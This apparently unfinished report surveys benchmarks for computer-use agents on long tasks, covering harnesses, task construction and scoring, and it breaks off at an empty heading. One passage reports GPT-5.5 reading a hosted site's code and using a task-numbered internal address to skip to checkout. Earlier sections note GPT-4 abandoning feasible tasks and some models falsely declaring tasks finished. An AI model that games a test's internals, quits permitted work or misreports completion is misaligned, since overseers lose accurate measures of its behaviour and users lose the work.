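# Benchmarks for computer-use agents on long tasks, and what they show about lost constraints and missed information

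## How an agent operates a computer, and how the first benchmarks tested it

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the program around it, that operates software on a person's behalf. The person types an instruction in ordinary language, such as to propose meeting dates by email, and the agent works through the same windows, menus and forms the person would use. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) includes only systems that carry out actions themselves, even if they do so by writing code, which excludes a chatbot that only explains which button to press.

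Researchers measure computer-use agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check on each result. On tasks that take a person a couple of minutes, the best agents of 2026 succeed nearly 90% of the time. Tests from the middle of that year on work of an hour or more found far lower scores. In those tests, agents repeatedly dropped requirements that the user had stated at the start and missed information that arrived while they were working. How an agent works step by step helps explain why these failures were hard to predict from short tasks.

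### The loop

An agent works in steps. At each step, the harness (the program around the model) takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction and some record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as clicking, typing text or pressing keys. The harness carries out the action, waits a moment for the software to respond, and takes another screenshot. This continues until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or until it runs out of steps.

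*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, made each action a line of Python code. For example, click(300, 540) clicks at that point on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels. Because actions are code, a model can use a loop to repeat one many times in a single step. Three special actions, WAIT, DONE and FAIL, don't use the mouse or keyboard. A model outputs FAIL to mark a task as infeasible.

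The length of the pause after each action affects what the model receives. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), the long-task successor to OSWorld, sets it at three seconds. If the pause is too short, the screenshot shows a half-loaded window, and loading can be slow. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes office software that took a full minute to open on a freshly started cloud machine. Whatever the length of the pause, the model receives only a series of still images, so it misses any notice that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

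Some harnesses send the model text instead of screenshots, or send both. The text is usually the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen with their names and positions. The tree saves the model from having to locate a button in an image, but a raw tree can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), so Xie and colleagues had to filter it heavily. Not all software provides a good tree. Sager and colleagues found that the field was moving from text towards screenshots.

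Xie and colleagues formally describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the computer is in a state *s*ₜ, the model receives an observation *o*ₜ and produces an action *a*ₜ, and a transition function *T* maps the pair (*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) to the next state *s*ₜ₊₁. At the end, a reward function gives a score between 0 and 1. The process is "partially observable" because the state includes every file, every unread email and every window behind the front one, while the observation is roughly what the screen currently shows. An agent that needs other information has to look for it and then remember what it found.

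How much an agent can remember depends partly on its harness. In the original OSWorld experiments, the harness gave the model only its three most recent observations and actions. Harnesses also differ in whether the model may run code, how long it may reason, and whether it can zoom in on part of the screen, and these choices affect scores considerably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, scored 72.1% in March 2026 according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the benchmark's official results. Steel.dev's *OSWorld*, a board that also collects companies' own figures, lists the same model at 78.5% on a harness that Anthropic had revised. The model reached 81.5% in a harness from the company Pointer that let it act through code. Because one model's scores varied by about nine points, comparing two models run on different harnesses is probably not worth much when their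 scores differ by less than that.

The step budget, the cap on how many rounds a task may take, has a similar effect. Yutori lists OpenAI's o3 at 9.1% with 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9%, 58.1% and 62.9% with the same budgets. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 31.2% with 15 steps to 43.9% with 50, then fell to 41.4% with 100, though the drop may be noise because each figure comes from a single run.

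A step can also contain several actions, because newer harnesses let a model issue a batch of actions before it looks at the screen again. In the *OSWorld 2.0* experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 actions in 103 steps per task with batching, and about 190 steps of one action each without it. Batching saves time and money, but the model doesn't see the result of each action before taking the next one in the batch.

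A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with every observation, piece of reasoning and action in order. A score gives only the outcome, so anyone who wants to know why an agent failed has to read the trajectory, which is slow for a task of several hundred steps.

### A short task, worked through

Every benchmark of this kind has four parts: a starting state, an instruction, a set of permitted actions, and an evaluator. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) includes a task small enough to show all four.

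The starting state is a copy of a Reddit-like discussion site, running on the researchers' machine and filled with real posts imported from the original. A script can reset it to the same condition before each attempt. The instruction is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent works in a web browser, where it can click, hover, type, press key combinations, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address. In the researchers' experiments, the model received the page as an accessibility tree with a number beside each element, so "click [1582]" clicked the element with that number.

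A successful run is short. The agent finds the forum for New York, opens the form for a new post, types a title and the question, submits, and stops. A small program called the evaluator then finds the address of the latest post, opens that page and extracts the text of the post. The agent passes if the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC".

An agent's route does not affect its score, so one that went through three other forums first would get the same mark as one that went straight there. Zhou and colleagues chose this because many earlier benchmarks had compared an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, and so marked down agents that reached the goal another way. The drawback is that somebody has to write a program that recognises every form of success. An agent that posted "Do I need a car in New York?" to the right forum would have done what the user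 wanted but would be marked as failing. Errors of this general kind are common enough to matter. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 failure verdicts from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong.

### WebArena and OSWorld

In July 2023, Zhou and colleagues introduced WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on working websites. Earlier benchmarks for web agents had mostly used toy pages or cached copies of real ones, where an agent could visit only what the designers had saved. The team went through about 200 entries from their own browser histories to choose which kinds of site to build, and settled on a shop, a forum, a site for software projects and a content management system. They also provided a map, a calculator, a scratchpad and a copy of Wikipedia. Because they hosted everything themselves, agents met no CAPTCHAs and the content didn't change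 between tests.

The benchmark has 812 tasks, made from 241 templates by changing names and details. Five computer science graduate students tried a sample of 170 and completed 78.24%, taking an average of 110 seconds per task. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14.41%.

Two of the paper's smaller findings remain relevant. First, when the prompt included an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. Second, of 61 task templates, GPT-4 completed every variant for only four. Success on one variant was weak evidence that it would complete another, even when a person would have considered them the same task.

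OSWorld followed in April 2024 and moved from the browser to the whole desktop. Each task runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can restore to a saved state. The machine runs Ubuntu and has the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, an email client, an image editor, a media player and a code editor. Of the 369 tasks, 268 need a single application and 101 need several. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should say so. Many tasks start with a document already open and half edited, since that is when people tend to want help. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on the set and wrote 134 different evaluation functions for it.

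For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the software. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best agent, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree alone, completed 12.24%. No model working only from screenshots completed more than 6%. On tasks that involved more than one application, no agent reached 8%, while the students did as well as they did on other tasks.

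In 2024, models mostly had trouble with seeing and clicking. They misjudged where buttons were on the screen, repeated the same useless action, and got stuck when an unexpected window popped up. They also knew too little about how particular programs work. Hardly any agent could have kept going for two hundred steps, so nobody could have said much about whether one would still remember a budget limit by then.

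### Repairs, and the climb to 90%

By mid-2025, scores had risen enough for faults in the test to interfere with measuring agents' performance. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, collected about 300 complaints from companies and researchers, and around ten people spent two months working on them. The lab released the revised benchmark in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified.

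Many of the complaints were about tasks that relied on the live internet. Some of these tasks used real shopping or travel sites that had since changed their layout, removed a feature or begun to block automated visitors. Other complaints were about loose wording. One task asked the agent to join two data files without saying what to do with the second header row. Another asked for double spacing in two paragraphs, but the evaluator accepted only one treatment of the blank line between them. XLANG Lab mostly loosened the evaluators to accept every reasonable answer, and rewrote instructions only where it had to, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. It also moved the tests to rented cloud machines, where 50 could run at once, which cut the time for a full evaluation from more than ten hours to minutes.

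The group also offered to run other people's agents and publish the results. It sorts the agents by type. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* site defines a general model as one that has computer use among its many abilities, a specialised model as one trained for computer use, and an agentic framework as a structured workflow around one or more models, often with one model to plan and another to find things on the screen. The table shows some of the scores over time. The first row comes from Xie and colleagues and the rest from Yutori, with dates from the official workbook.

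| Date | System | Type | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 | General model | 12.24% | 15 steps, original tasks |
| Jul 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | General model | 43.9% | 50 steps |
| Aug 2025 | CoACT-1 | Agentic framework | 60.8% | 150 steps |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General model | 62.9% | 100 steps |
| Dec 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Agentic framework | 72.6% | 100 steps, ten attempts per task |
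| Feb 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Agentic framework | 74.5% | 100 steps |
| Apr 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | General model | 73.1% | 100 steps |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Agentic framework | 83.6% | 100 steps |
| Jul 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Agentic framework | 90.2% | 100 steps |
| Aug 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | General model | 86.0% | 100 steps |

The December 2025 result was the first in the official list above the human baseline, but the system needed ten attempts at each task. With one attempt, the same kind of system scored 66.0%. Lenovo's HIPPO Agent passed the baseline on a single attempt two months later, and a general model did so in April. The 90.2% system comes from a company in Zhejiang, and the Hangzhou reporter 赵 (2026) wrote in *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* that it was the first from a Chinese team to lead the board. In October 2026, Steel.dev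 listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%, a score Alibaba measured itself and about the same as Claude Fable 5's.

A score above the human baseline is less impressive than it sounds. The 72.36% baseline comes from a 2024 test in which students used unfamiliar programs to attempt the tasks, which had not yet been repaired. XLANG Lab kept this figure when it relaunched the benchmark and did not test people again. Broken or unclear tasks surely caused some of the students' failures, and some of those tasks have since become easier to pass. A practised user would very likely score above 72% on the repaired tasks, but nobody seems to have checked.

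Still, agents did learn to use a desktop, since a rise from 12% to about 90% in little more than two years is far too large for repairs and generous harnesses to explain.

### Why a high score said little about longer work

The agents learned to do small tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld task by task when the best scores were near 70%. It found that most tasks needed fewer than ten clicks, text entries or key presses. A typical task, which needs six such actions, is to fill the background layer of an already open image with green. Only about 5% of tasks needed more than fifty, such as marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet.

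The reviewers also found that many of the benchmark's tasks require little use of a graphical interface. About 15% need only a terminal, where a user types commands, and in another 30% a model can replace much of the clicking with a short script. Roughly one task in ten had an error that made it invalid, and in many others the hardest part was working out what the instruction meant. Epoch AI seems about right in concluding that a near-perfect score would show that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs.

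These tasks differ from office work mainly in length. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that tasks in the first OSWorld took people about two minutes and agents about 30 steps, and involved 1.35 applications on average. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues called their own tasks "long-horizon" at under two minutes each, when the term covered much shorter tasks than it does now. XLANG Lab said in its 2025 announcement that it had avoided tasks that involved long completion times, in-depth use of professional software or events that unfold while the agent works. Sager and colleagues surveyed 33 datasets and also listed low task complexity among the field's main gaps.

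An agent that scores 86% on short tasks could score far lower on long ones. Suppose a task takes 30 steps, each step carries the same small chance of a fatal mistake, and mistakes are independent. An agent that finishes 86% of such tasks gets each step right about 99.5% of the time. Over 300 steps, it would finish only about 22% of tasks (0.86^10). This estimate is crude, and the true figure would be higher because real agents sometimes notice a mistake and undo it. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also found that agents can score lower on subgoals than on whole tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on a set of more than 300 tasks marked by their subgoals, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

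The calculation could just as easily be too optimistic, because it assumes step 250 is no harder than step 5. Late in a long task, an agent has to act on things it read hundreds of screens earlier, some of which may have changed since. The short benchmarks could barely test this. In a six-click task, an agent has little chance to forget what the user wanted, and no new information arrives partway through, such as an email saying that the order has changed.

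## How a long, realistic task is built

A benchmark that tests whether an agent forgets requirements or misses new information needs tasks that last hundreds of steps and depend on facts from many places. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, has 108 such tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps per task when it took one action at a time. Tasks like these take a long time to build, and the way a team builds them determines which failures the benchmark can detect.

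### Where the tasks came from

People rarely publish complete professional workflows, because the work usually involves private data or a company's own tools. Public material consists mostly of introductory tutorials and questions about single problems. The OSWorld 2.0 team therefore tried four ways of collecting task ideas, one of which produced about 90% of the final tasks.

That source was a small group of annotators whom the team trained itself. Each annotator first learned a field by watching tutorials, reading the software's documentation and trying the programs. They then drafted tasks based on Reddit discussions, online tutorials and their own work, and specified the instruction, input files and expected result for each. A second annotator looked for tasks that were infeasible, ambiguous or too similar to existing ones. The annotators also prepared the files, set up the environment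 and wrote the scoring code for their own tasks.

The other three methods produced little:

- Interviews with practitioners gave good ideas but took too much time to do in large numbers.
- Questionnaires were quick to send out, but respondents misjudged how complex a task should be and rarely answered follow-up questions about missing details.
- A language model proposed many tasks quickly, but its input files were unrealistic and its workflows often strung together unrelated operations. It also failed to foresee other valid solutions, which left loopholes in the scoring.

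The team kept the model's proposals only as a source of ideas.

*OSWorld 2.0* describes its workflows as authentic, which seems only partly right. The materials are mostly real, but people who had learned a profession from tutorials wrote most of the tasks. A working accountant or film editor would probably do some of them differently. The mix of subjects also seems to reflect a university lab's view of work, since research, education and creative production make up over 40% of the tasks.

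### The two admission criteria

A task's length had to come from steps that depended on one another, so typing in fifty similar records or completing a list of unrelated errands would not qualify. The team accepted tasks that stayed inside one program if the agent had to plan, carry out and check a complete piece of work.

One such task gives the agent an engineering drawing of a metal bracket and asks for a matching 3D model in FreeCAD, a design program. The instruction names no FreeCAD operations. The agent has to read dimensions from several views of the part, decide how to construct it, compare the model with a reference picture and revise the model. One recorded attempt took 202 steps and still got the main cylinder's diameter wrong. Even when a task stays within one program, an early misreading of the drawing can spoil everything the agent builds afterwards.

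The team also required each task to be realistic, meaning that the agent should have to find the relevant information. In the short benchmarks, the instruction often contains nearly everything the agent needs. In these tasks, much of that information is in attachments, old messages, account records and previously submitted forms.

### A workspace that agrees with itself

Each task starts from a computer that appears to be in use, which may have open documents and browser tabs, files on the desktop, and messages from earlier in the week. Annotators build this around one user profile and check that names, dates, amounts and past submissions match wherever they appear. In a travel expense task, for example, the total on an emailed receipt has to match a charge in the user's bank account.

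This checking is tedious, but the scores would mean little without it. Many tasks contain deliberate contradictions, and the agent has to work out which source to trust. If an annotator accidentally added another, an agent could reason correctly and still fail.

The team collected or adapted real documents where it could, partly because they are messier than invented ones. A real rental receipt lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total, so an agent has several plausible amounts to choose from. The team used invented records where it needed to protect privacy or control the task.

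### Websites the evaluator can read

Email, banking and team chat are hard to include in a benchmark because live sites had already broken tasks in the first OSWorld, and a real bank account can't be reset after every attempt. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore uses versions that its team built or hosted. It reports 31 of these sites, although its appendix lists 48 by name.

Each site keeps its contents in a JSON record, a structured text file that a program can easily read and change. A run works as follows:

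1. While building the task, an annotator opens a management page on the site, edits the record and exports it.
2. Before the run, a setup script loads that record, so every agent starts with the same emails, transactions or appointments.
3. During the run, the agent is meant to use the site through the browser, as a person would, and its actions change the record.
4. After the run, the evaluator reads the final record and any files that the agent uploaded.

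One task asks the agent to add student project defences to a calendar and delete only the personal events that clash with them. The calendar stores its events as data, so the evaluator can check that the right ones were added, deleted and kept without interpreting a screenshot.

The sites also use a browser cookie to tell users apart, so several agents can work on copies of the same inbox at once without affecting one another. Most sites have invented names, such as MailHub for a Gmail-like service and TeamChat for a Slack-like one. Agents can reach the open web, so if the mail site were called Gmail, an agent that closed the tab might look for the real one.

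Hosting the sites makes runs repeatable, but it also lets agents find parts of the test's internal workings. In one hotel-booking task, GPT-5.5 had trouble with a moving pop-up and began reading the site's code. It found internal addresses containing the task's number and used one to open the checkout page without choosing a room on the screen. A real travel site also has internal addresses, but they don't contain a test's task number. *OSWorld 2.0* lists this kind of exploitation among its limitations, and the problem may become more common as agents get better at reading code.

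### New messages and a user who answers

Because the team controls the websites, it can also change a task while the agent is working. Setup scripts include hooks, pieces of code that deliver an email or chat message during the run. In a purchase-order task, for instance, the agent receives corrections to the rules after it has started applying them. An agent that read the chat only at the start would fill in the form using outdated rules.

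Some tasks can't be completed from the files and websites alone. A document may be missing, or two records may conflict in a way that only the user can settle. The agent can then ask a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model must answer only from a fixed set of facts for that task. Otherwise it might invent an answer that made the task easier for one agent than for another.

To check the simulator, the team prepared 20 situations from each of 20 tasks and had people judge the replies. The judges found all of Sonnet 4.6's replies reasonable, and about 96% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The simulator therefore seems reliable enough for its narrow job. But real users may answer late, misunderstand the question or change their minds, and this setup doesn't test how an agent copes with that.

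### Checking that a task is fair

Each finished task went through three rounds of checking. First, a coding agent used the expected solutions to write tests for the scoring program. Two people then independently completed the whole task and checked that the instruction and workspace contained enough to solve it, and that the checkpoints (the scored conditions on the final state) covered the main work. Finally, several strong agents attempted the task, and the team read their trajectories to find solutions that the annotator hadn't expected.

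The team looked for scoring checks that could pass an agent that hadn't done the job. For example, if the task was to find the shortest walking route and the evaluator checked only the stops, a driving route would pass. The team also looked for checks so strict that they could fail a correct answer over harmless formatting. Annotators revised the task or its scoring when they found such a problem, and removed tasks that stayed ambiguous or impossible.

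The trial runs are probably the most useful of the three rounds, because agents take shortcuts that people wouldn't think of. But the runs expose only the shortcuts those agents took, so a stronger model may find others.

The team publishes fixed releases so that scores stay comparable after later repairs. Each release specifies the exact tasks, website code, testing code and machine images, and any correction goes into a new release. The launch results all use the release dated 24 June 2026.

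### How long the tasks are, and what makes them hard

The 1.6-hour median is about 48 times that of the first OSWorld, but it is a rough estimate. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, and the team took the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints. If one annotator said one to two hours and the other said two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the task would count as about 137 minutes (√(90 × 210)). Individual times could easily be off by half an hour or more, but this matters little for the overall comparison because nearly 70% of the tasks have estimates above an hour.

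Long tasks don't always involve several programs. Just under 65% of tasks require at least two applications or websites, and the rest require in-depth work in one. Sixty-two tasks require a browser and 14 require the email site, while most specialised programs appear in only one to three tasks.

Annotators also labelled each task with the kinds of difficulty it contains, using ten labels. They applied 290 labels in total, or about 2.7 per task.

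| Challenge type | Tasks | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-source reasoning | 46 | Combine facts from separate emails, documents, websites or records |
| Visual-spatial precision | 45 | Get positions, shapes, alignment or timing exactly right |
| Implicit-state inference | 43 | Work out where to find a necessary fact that nobody has stated |
| Multi-item state tracking | 43 | Keep many rows, events or records correct, including exceptions |
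| Conflict disambiguation | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory or outdated sources to follow |
| Multimodal editing | 30 | Produce or edit images, video, audio, 3D models or medical scans |
| Tutorial following | 22 | Learn a procedure from a guide, a video or earlier work, and adapt it |
| Dynamic environment | 10 | Change the plan when a new message changes the requirements |
| Streaming interaction | 6 | Act on a screen that keeps changing between screenshots |
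| Proactive interaction | 6 | Notice that something is missing or wrong, and ask the user |

Some of these labels cover different kinds of tasks. "Tutorial following" includes filling in a visa form with a written guide open in the next tab. It also includes restyling new slides to match an existing presentation, where the agent has no guide and has to infer the rules from the old slides.

Dynamic-environment and streaming tasks are easy to confuse. In a dynamic-environment task, new information changes what the user wants. In a streaming task, the goal stays the same, but something on the screen moves. For example, an agent may click where a screenshot showed a pop-up's close button after the pop-up has moved. Of the two, better memory would help only with dynamic-environment tasks.

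The labels in the table also limit what the benchmark can show about lost constraints and missed information. Only ten tasks are labelled as having requirements that change during the run, so the result of a single task moves that group's completion rate by ten percentage points. Lost constraints have no label. They can occur in almost any of the 108 tasks, so there are more chances to observe them, but researchers have to read trajectories to tell whether the agent forgot a requirement, misunderstood it or never found it.

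### Other ways to make a task long

Four other benchmarks from 2026 make tasks long in different ways. None gives the agent new instructions during a run, so they offer more evidence about how well agents keep track of a task than about how well they notice changes to it.

The most direct method is repetition, which OSWorld 2.0 rules out as a source of difficulty. Wu, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Marathon*, built 100 tasks such as entering a stack of receipts into an expense report or marking a class's exam papers. Each has an opening phase, the same procedure for each of *N* items, and a closing phase such as a summary or submission. If *l* is the number of steps in a phase, the total length is

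*L* = *l*(opening) + *l*₁ + *l*₂ + … + *l*ₙ + *l*(closing)

with *n* equal to the number of items. The tasks take people roughly 50 to 200 steps, and a designer can lengthen one by adding more receipts.

The items still affect one another because they share a form. An amount in the wrong field can displace the next entry, and any wrong amount makes the summary wrong. When Wu and colleagues used a coordinating program, or orchestrator, to give each item to a separate agent, the results got worse because later agents inherited earlier mistakes. A human demonstration of the procedure on a few items helped more.

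GPT-5.4 was the best agent, scoring 68.29 and 51.39 on the two overall measures. On business expense reports, it scored 82.90 and 61.22, while people scored 93.31 and 82.84. People also made errors, as expected on tedious work.

Repetition makes it easy to vary a task's length without changing the type of work, and the 12 environments the team built are easy to reset. The drawback is less variety. An agent that has learned to process one receipt has learned much of the task, whereas in OSWorld 2.0 the two-hundredth step may require something quite different from the first.

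A second approach is to give the agent a large personal history to search. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a desktop built for one user, Michael Scott, the office manager from the television comedy *The Office*. The desktop has 17 imitation web applications containing about 42,000 linked records, among them 2,398 emails and 1,812 bank transactions. A trip to Philadelphia appears as a booking, two bank charges, a calendar entry, boarding passes, emails and chat messages. New actions also create linked records, so ordering food adds a bank charge and a confirmation email.

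All 184 tasks here share one workspace, whereas OSWorld 2.0 builds a separate one for each task. Sharing a workspace allows requests such as how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries, which the agent must work out from his orders because nobody has written it down. The tasks are adapted from 2,749 requests that users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, had described in an online community. These requests are arguably better evidence of what people want from an assistant than an annotator's guess.

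Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 55.4% of the tasks, the best result in the June 2026 paper. Its rate fell from 66% on tasks with one application to 36% on those with seven or more. A saved snapshot restores the desktop before each task, so runs are repeatable, and the work of creating the records is spread over the whole set of tasks. The main weakness is that there is only one user, Michael Scott. He is also a famous character from The Office, so a model that has read about the series may correctly guess who his colleagues are without looking them up.

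Both of these benchmarks imitate websites. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team at Carnegie Mellon University, uses real ones. The team recruited 248 people in the US and UK, who labelled parts of their own browsing histories as tasks. The participants submitted 2,380 short browsing sessions, of which the team kept 696. GPT-5.4 joined related sessions into longer tasks, which the researchers checked. This produced 90 of the benchmark's 200 tasks. The researchers wrote another 30. GPT-5.4 generated the remaining 80 from examples, and people reviewed the results.

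The tasks therefore draw on real browsing, but often combine it artificially. One easy task asks for a Brussels sprouts recipe, the availability of a particular cooking pot and a video about installing a dishwasher part. It would probably not have qualified for OSWorld 2.0, because it is a list of errands. The parts of harder tasks are more closely related, as in planning a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums with dates, transport and places to stay.

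In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of the tasks within 100 steps, including 97.8% of the easy ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. The web version of *Odysseys* reports that the same model reached 76.5% with 200 steps, so more than half of its failures at 100 steps may have come from running out of steps. The most common remaining failure was collecting the information but never writing the document the user had asked for.

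Live websites have all the clutter of real browsing, and benchmark designers don't have to build them. A 100-step attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $2.50 and took half an hour. But the sites change, so nobody can rerun the April test under the same conditions. The tasks also avoid logins and purchases, so they leave out much of what people would want an assistant to do.

The fourth approach is to start from work that professionals have already finished. For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked more than 250 experts to submit past projects, many of which had taken days or weeks. Reviewers wanted whole pieces of work, such as moving a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking, cutting out, compositing and colour matching. They rejected small operations such as applying a colour filter to a video. Engineers turned accepted projects into runnable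 tasks, and a committee of experts checked the reference answers.

The collection has 1,490 task instances across 55 fields. The team has published only 150 and keeps most of the others private so that developers can't train on them. OSWorld 2.0 published all its tasks, which makes its results easier to inspect but also makes it more likely that developers will train on them.

Agents may use whatever tools suit the job, including code, and only 34% of the public tasks rely mainly on graphical software. Even on those tasks, agents often wrote scripts instead. OpenAI's Codex harness with GPT-5.5 had the best overall result, fully completing 24.0% of the tasks. No system completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. A typical attempt cost between $3 and $10, compared with about $72 per task for Claude Opus 4.8's best OSWorld 2.0 run.

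Of the five designs, this one has the strongest claim to professional realism. It is less useful for finding out whether agents lose track of things, because an agent can remember all its instructions and still fail if it doesn't know how to do the job. When Sun and colleagues sorted the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a poor approach, which they attribute mainly to missing professional knowledge.

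Scores from these benchmarks aren't directly comparable, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was tested on four of the five, which gives at least one common reference point. The table shows the share of tasks completed in full, except for OS-Marathon, where it repeats the two overall measures.

| Benchmark | What makes tasks long | Tasks | Best launch result | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Steps that depend on one another | 108 | 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
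| *OS-Marathon* | Repetition | 100 | 68.29 / 51.39, GPT-5.4 | — |
| *MyPCBench* | One person's records across many applications | 184 | 55.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.1% |
| *Odysseys* | Chained browsing on live websites | 200 | 44.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Finished professional projects | 1,490, about 150 of them public | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 | 9.9% |

The same model scored 72.1% on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified. It scored lower on every kind of long task, though by very different amounts. It averaged 253 steps on OSWorld 2.0, 80 on Odysseys and 46 on MyPCBench. These averages differ partly because OSWorld 2.0 allowed 500 steps, while the other two benchmarks stopped agents after about 100 rounds.

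A benchmark's design can change which model scores higher. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld 2.0, by 13.0% to 8.3%, and on Agents' Last Exam, by 21.1% to 9.9% in the same harness. On MyPCBench, GPT-5.5 scored 29.3% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.1%. Jang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were especially prone on MyPCBench to declaring a task finished before they had made the changes the user wanted.

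## How a task is scored, and how the score can be wrong

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, but earned 54.8% of the available credit in the same runs. Both figures depend on a scoring program that can make mistakes.

### Two scores from the same checkpoints

The first OSWorld scored each task as pass or fail. On a task of several hundred steps, an agent that got one form field wrong would score zero, the same as an agent that did nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore scores each task's checkpoints separately. Each task has 27.25 checkpoints on average, some of which count more than others.

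Let *c*ᵢₖ be 1 if the final state satisfies checkpoint *k* of task *i*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w*ᵢₖ be the checkpoint's weight. The partial score of one task is then

*s*ᵢ = (Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ *c*ᵢₖ) / (Σₖ *w*ᵢₖ)

and for a benchmark of *N* tasks,

partial score = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ

binary completion = (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

Suppose an expense claim has 27 checkpoints of equal weight, and the agent gets everything right except the account code for the hotel. Its partial score is 26/27, or 96.3%. If the account code had three times the weight of the other checkpoints, the score would be 26/29, or 89.7%. In either case, the task scores zero on binary completion.

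In one run on an expense claim, Claude worked for 493 steps across five applications and submitted the report. It scored 0.76 because it had entered a slightly wrong location for the daily allowance and left a few images out of the attachments. A finance office would probably send that claim back, so binary completion is closer to what a user cares about. Partial score is more useful to a developer checking whether an agent is making progress. It doesn't measure the share of work saved, because annotators set the weights by judgement and the user may have to recheck the whole claim to find the mistakes.

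The two measures can also rank agents differently. At launch, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 with batched actions (49.5% against 48.9%), but it completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

An agent can earn a high partial score even if it drops a requirement on most tasks. For example, an agent that forgets a required file name may fail only one of a task's 27 checkpoints. It then loses less than four points on the partial score for that task, but under binary scoring it fails the whole task.

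### Failures cluster by task

Binary completion is strict when a task has many checkpoints. If an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints with probability 0.95, and the results were independent, it would complete about 25% of tasks (0.95^27). With probability 0.99, it would complete 76%. To complete half, it would need a probability of about 0.975 per checkpoint.

The launch results don't fit this model. If each checkpoint had an independent 54.8% chance of being passed, an agent would complete about one task in eleven million (0.548^27). Claude Opus 4.8 completed roughly one in five, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

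Completed tasks account for 20.6 of the 54.8 points, and the other 34.2 are spread over the remaining 79.4% of tasks, so the average unfinished task earned about 43% of its credit. The expense claim fits *OSWorld 2.0*'s description of strict completion as the hard "last mile", but most of the shortfall came from tasks that were much further from done.

Clustering could arise because some tasks are easier than others for nearly every agent. Failures at several checkpoints in one task may also share a cause, as when an agent misreads a budget rule and then fills in six rows incorrectly.

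Some evidence suggests that tasks differ consistently in difficulty. A Stanford lab's page on *OSWorld 2.0* reports a Rasch model, a standard tool from educational testing, fitted to 1,835 results from eight AI systems. The model gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty *z*, and predicts success with probability σ(θ − *z* + *c*), where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 and *c* appears to adjust for the test conditions. On results held out of the fitting, its AUC was 0.937, which means it would give a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. Part of this accuracy must come from the large gaps between strong and weak systems, and the held-out results came from the same systems and tasks as the rest. Still, it would be hard to predict so well if task difficulty were not fairly stable.

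Newer results show the same pattern with higher scores. According to Snorkel AI's page on *OSWorld 2.0*, by August 2026 Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort had fully completed 44.33% of tasks and earned a partial score of 77.67%. If success on each part of a task were independent of the others, it would have completed about 0.1% of tasks. The average unfinished task now earned about 60% of its credit.

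The 44.33% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, but it matches 43 out of 97, so eleven tasks may have no score. Counting those as failures would lower the result to 39.8%, which is still almost double the best launch result.

### Scoring programs and model judges

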